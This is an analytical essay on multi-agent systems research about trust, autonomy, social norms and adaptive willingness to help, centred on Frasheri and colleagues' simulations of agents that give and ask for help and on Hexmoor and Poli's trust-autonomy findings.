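Both claims could be true if they concern different agents. An agent that others trust can gain more freedom, whereas an agent that trusts others comes to depend on them. This is an interpretation, because the abstract does not specify whose trust or autonomy the experiments measured.

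The interpretation holds only if autonomy is a relation between agents, so that one act of trust can raise B's autonomy and lower A's. A must also act on its trust by giving B a parcel, and leave B some choice about how to deliver it. Finally, A must give up a decision it could have made itself. If A could never have reached the far bank, relying on B doesn't reduce what A can do.

That last condition often fails, which weakens the claim that trusting others lowers autonomy. If A trusts B, it may be able to accept orders it would otherwise have to refuse. *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023), a philosophical chapter about autonomy as self-government, goes further and argues that autonomy requires appropriate trust. An autonomous agent treats itself as answerable for the commitments that guide its actions, so it has to be open to outside criticism, which inappropriate mistrust shuts out.

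The chapter doesn't refute the interpretation, because self-government is different from independence from a named party, but it does show why such independence may be worth little. A dispatcher who disbelieves every report from the robots still controls every route, but will keep sending the robots to a closed bridge. The chapter also acknowledges the opposite danger, that others can exploit an agent's openness to correction to manipulate it.

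Being trusted can also limit an agent's freedom. A dispatcher who trusts B may give it all the urgent parcels. B then has more say over how it makes each delivery but less over which deliveries it makes, and it may no longer have time to help A.

Benevolence has a larger role in a different explanation. Suppose robots in an unhelpful fleet attach conditions to every favour, such as which street the other robot must use, while robots in a helpful fleet attach none. The table shows invented figures for two robots in each fleet.

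| Fleet | Robot's trust in its partners | Route decisions it makes itself, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0.2 | 5 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4 | 3 |
| Helpful | 0.6 | 8 |
| Helpful | 0.8 | 6 |

Within each fleet, trust trades off against autonomy because the more trusting robot hands over more decisions. Trust and autonomy also show an affinity across the fleets, since both are higher where the robots are more benevolent. This pattern fits the central role that Hexmoor and Poli give to benevolence at least as well as it fits the explanation based on who trusts whom, and both could be correct. An experimenter could separate them by holding benevolence constant and recording each agent's trust and autonomy instead of group averages.

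"Affinity" and "tradeoff" may also be compatible descriptions. Hexmoor had already used "affinity" in 2002 for the relation between autonomy and power. If the word means only that two quantities are closely connected, a tradeoff is one kind of affinity.

### Norms on both sides

The same two researchers, Poli and Hexmoor, reached a clearer result about norms. *Social Norms Accentuate Agent Trust and Attenuate Agent Autonomy* (2004) examines attributes of norms that increase trust and reduce autonomy, and shows experimentally how trust and autonomy change with different patterns of adherence. Yet in the 2008 model, norms are among the main contributors to autonomy.

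Norms could both reduce and increase an agent's autonomy if they limit its options but make others more willing to leave it alone. Suppose B knows ten routes to the clinic. It can choose freely among three but needs the dispatcher's approval for the other seven. B then adopts a norm of staying away from schools, which rules out two routes. After a few weeks, the dispatcher knows what to expect and lets B choose freely among the remaining eight. B has lost two routes, but the number it can choose without asking has risen from three to eight.

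The gain depends on B following the norm consistently. If B drives past the school on some days, the dispatcher has no reason to give up the approvals. Poli and Hexmoor likewise define stability as a result of predictable behaviour.

The effect of a norm on autonomy also depends on who follows it. If custom requires A to open the gate for any robot carrying medicine, A loses some discretion over the gate, and B no longer has to bargain with A. The norm lowers A's autonomy and raises B's, so their average could rise or fall.

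A less interesting explanation is that norms may "contribute" to autonomy only in the sense that they enter the calculation, possibly with a negative sign. Another is that the definition of autonomy may have changed between the papers. Hexmoor's 2002 model defines autonomy as liberty over one's preferences, which a norm will usually restrict, while in the 2008 model autonomy tracks social suitability, so following norms could easily raise it.

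Work with human participants supports the link between norms and trust. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* reports an experiment in which people trusted a robot that conformed to social norms more than one that violated them, and also saw more agency in it. Following norms therefore need not make a robot seem less like an independent agent. Perceived agency correlated with trust regardless of how much the robot followed norms. The researchers infer that people trust a robot more when they see more agency in it, though the correlation would look the same if trust led people to see more agency. Neither measure shows whether people would let the robot make more decisions.

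### Agents that choose when to help

Frasheri and colleagues give their simulated agents no ranks, so no agent can order another to help. Each agent's willingness to give help is the probability that it will accept a request. They built the agents in two configurations.

In the simpler configuration, an agent is idle, carrying out a task, or considering a request. If it accepts a request while it is busy, it abandons its current task for good. When an agent's task depends on another task that a different agent can do, it asks for help. It asks the agent that has been most helpful in the past with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise picks one at random so that it keeps learning about the others. It waits for up to 60 seconds. If no help comes, it tries alone, with about a 30 per cent chance of success.

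The researchers measured two ratios:

completion degree = dependent tasks completed / dependent tasks attempted

dropout degree = all tasks not completed / all tasks attempted

The experiments compared five fixed levels of willingness from 0 to 1, five levels of dependency from 10 to 100 per cent of tasks, and populations of 10 and 30 agents, with three runs of each combination.

When 10 per cent of tasks were dependent and nobody was willing to help, agents completed about 30 per cent of their dependent tasks, which was what they could manage alone. Willing agents completed more, without a noticeable rise in dropped tasks. As dependency increased, agents dropped more tasks. When every task was dependent, they again completed about 30 per cent, as if nobody had helped. Population size made no visible difference.

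Chains of requests probably explain much of this collapse. Suppose every robot is busy and always agrees to help. A asks B, so B drops its parcel. If B's new task is itself dependent, B asks a third robot, which drops its parcel too, and so on. If a share d of tasks is dependent, the expected number of abandoned tasks per request is:

1 + d + d² + … = 1 / (1 − d)

One request leads to about 1.1 abandoned tasks when d is 10 per cent, 2 when it is 50 per cent, and 4 when it is 75 per cent. When every task is dependent, the chain can continue indefinitely. Benevolent robots can therefore badly disrupt each other's work by always agreeing to help. A designer could prevent much of this disruption by letting helpers resume their abandoned tasks, which these agents could not do.

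#### Letting willingness change

The researchers then made each agent's willingness depend on its own performance. An agent raises its willingness by 0.05 if its dropout degree is below 0.3 and lowers it by 0.05 if its dropout degree is above 0.7. Between those limits, the change depends on whether the agent has recently been dropping more tasks or fewer. For example, if B has dropped 4 of its last 20 tasks, its dropout degree is 0.2, so it raises its willingness by 0.05.

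At low levels of dependency, agents with changing willingness completed more dependent tasks than agents with fixed willingness, and the results were best when all agents could change. Part of this advantage may come from being more helpful rather than from being able to adapt. When agents drop few tasks, the rule keeps raising their willingness, so a group that starts at 0.3 may soon be far more helpful than a group fixed at 0.3.

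In a related experiment, *Comparison Between Static and Dynamic Willingness to Interact in Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, 2018) compares two ways of updating willingness, adjusting either the same starting value at every interaction or the latest value. Suppose B starts at 0.5 and gets two reasons in a row to add 0.05. Its willingness is 0.55 both times under the first method, but reaches 0.60 under the second. For certain initial settings, the first method produced the highest number of completed tasks that needed assistance. It also preserves something like a stable disposition, because B always returns to its original level of goodwill. Under the second method, B's experience can eventually erase that level.

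### Judging the asker and the group

The second configuration adds a battery that runs down and a willingness to ask for help. An agent that lacks the power, equipment, knowledge, ability or tools for a task always asks. If it has all five, its willingness falls by five steps, then rises or falls by one step for each of four other factors: danger in the surroundings, how unhelpful others have been, the agent's own performance, and its progress. As printed, the rule oddly always leaves an agent that has everything it needs less willing to ask than it was at the start, even if all four factors favour asking, because four steps up can't offset five steps down.

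Nine factors affect willingness to give help, each raising or lowering it by 0.05. Suppose B's willingness is 0.5 when A asks for help. B has the power and the other four means it needs, has been completing its tasks, and is making good progress, so these seven factors add 0.35. The road has become more dangerous and A has been refusing B's requests more often, so these two factors subtract 0.10, leaving B's willingness at 0.75. If A had been refusing less often, it would have been 0.85. A's refusals therefore make B only 10 percentage points less willing to help, which is weak protection against a robot that accepts help but never gives it.

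Frasheri and colleagues therefore added a further rule based on perceived helpfulness, the share of an agent's requests that another agent has accepted. (The printed formula for the second configuration has this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake.) Each agent also averages the perceived helpfulness of everyone it has dealt with, and the researchers call this average part of the population's culture. When A asks B for help, B responds as follows:

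| Has A accepted more than half of B's requests? | Is the group's average above half? | B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Raises its willingness by k steps of 0.05 |
| No | Yes | Lowers its willingness slightly at first, then to 0.1 after three unhelpful interactions |
| No | No | Lowers its willingness to 0.1 immediately |

This combines reciprocity with a general level of trust. A's own record matters most, but when that record is poor, B's willingness to help A also depends on how the other robots behave. Suppose A has refused B once because A's battery was low. B becomes 5 percentage points less willing to help A if the rest of the fleet is helpful, but will help A only one time in ten if the fleet is unhelpful, even though A did the same thing in both cases.

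The record also ignores whether help succeeds. It counts acceptances, so a robot that always agrees and always fails looks perfectly helpful. Frasheri and colleagues recognise this and suggest combining perceived helpfulness with perceived expertise and workload. The record also ignores the size of a favour, which Sen's balance includes. And since B learns about A only by asking A for help, a self-sufficient robot may never find out who is exploiting it.

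#### Three mixed populations

To test the rule, the researchers mixed two kinds of agent. Helpful agents started with a willingness of 1 to give help and 0 to ask for it, and selfish agents started the other way round. Agents needed help with 20 per cent of tasks. The researchers ran each scenario with populations of 10 and 30 and averaged the results over three runs.

Without the new rule, a single helpful agent among selfish ones attempted more dependent tasks for others than for itself. With the rule, it attempted more for itself, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis that the rule reduces exploitation. The direction of this change is unsurprising because, under the rule, the agent refuses nine out of ten requests from unhelpful agents. The size of the change is hard to judge because the runs without the rule lasted one hour and those with it lasted three.

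When one selfish agent worked among helpful ones, the group gradually stopped helping it, and it completed fewer dependent tasks. The selfish agent did better in the group of 30 than in the group of 10. This difference arises because each agent learns from its own experience, not because the rule specifies it. If each helpful agent gives up after three refusals, it takes 27 refusals for all 9 to stop helping in the smaller group and 87 for all 29 in the larger one. Sharing opinions would speed this up but could expose the agents to lies, which were a problem for Sen's agents.

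In one version of this scenario, k was raised from 4 to 8, so that an agent responds more strongly to others' helpfulness. The selfish agent became more helpful and completed more tasks as a result. This may be because the others require it to accept more than half of their requests. If its willingness would otherwise be 0.2, a k of 4 raises it to 0.4, which isn't enough, while a k of 8 raises it to 0.6. A small change in responsiveness may therefore decide whether an agent joins in or is excluded. The result doesn't show which value of k real agents would have.

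When half the population was selfish, helpful agents still limited their losses and completed more tasks on average than selfish ones, but they did worse than in a mostly helpful population. In this configuration, an agent that has tried everyone still chooses whom to ask at random 40 per cent of the time. In a group of ten with five selfish agents, five of a helpful agent's nine possible partners are selfish. If all nine could do the task, random choice would send about 22 per cent of its requests to selfish agents (0.4 × 5/9), compared with about 4 per cent when only one is selfish. The researchers suggest that helpful agents should choose partners from among themselves.

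These experiments used abstract tasks, which the program simulated by pausing. Frasheri's thesis, *Modelling and Control of the Collaborative Behavior of Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (2020), applies willingness to interact to robots that search for and follow moving targets and to mobile sensors that must cover an area, and compares it with established methods in each field. These problems are a harder test because they exist independently of the rules for giving help. The thesis also combines the approach with a central mission planner, so that agents can handle local problems themselves and request new plans less often.

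### What happened to the agents' autonomy

These simulations measure task completion, so working out how autonomy changed requires applying the dependence account that Frasheri and colleagues adopt. Some of the results are unexpected.

A selfish agent in a helpful group has little autonomy while it can exploit the others, because it relies on them for so much. Once they refuse to help, it has to do its tasks alone, so it becomes more autonomous from them but completes less. An agent that becomes more helpful keeps receiving help and so stays dependent on the others.

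The lone helper among selfish agents also becomes more autonomous, but for a better reason. As it learns that the others rarely help, it stops letting their requests interrupt its work. Its autonomy rises as its trust in them falls, as a tradeoff between the two would predict. However, this follows directly from a rule that agents refuse those they consider unhelpful. If a designer made mistrustful agents seek more approval instead, the same loss of trust would lower their autonomy. A simulation with a built-in link like this can show how far the link's effects spread through a group and where they become harmful, but not whether the link exists outside the program.

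Nothing here tests the other half of the interpretation, that trusted agents gain more freedom. An agent with a good record receives more help, but it gets no more say over how to do a task, because the tasks have no internal choices to make. To test this, a simulation would have to let A give B either a street-by-street route or just an address, and track which A chose as B's record improved. The rule for that choice would have to come from observing people or robots that make it, because programming A to give trusted partners more freedom would assume the result being tested.
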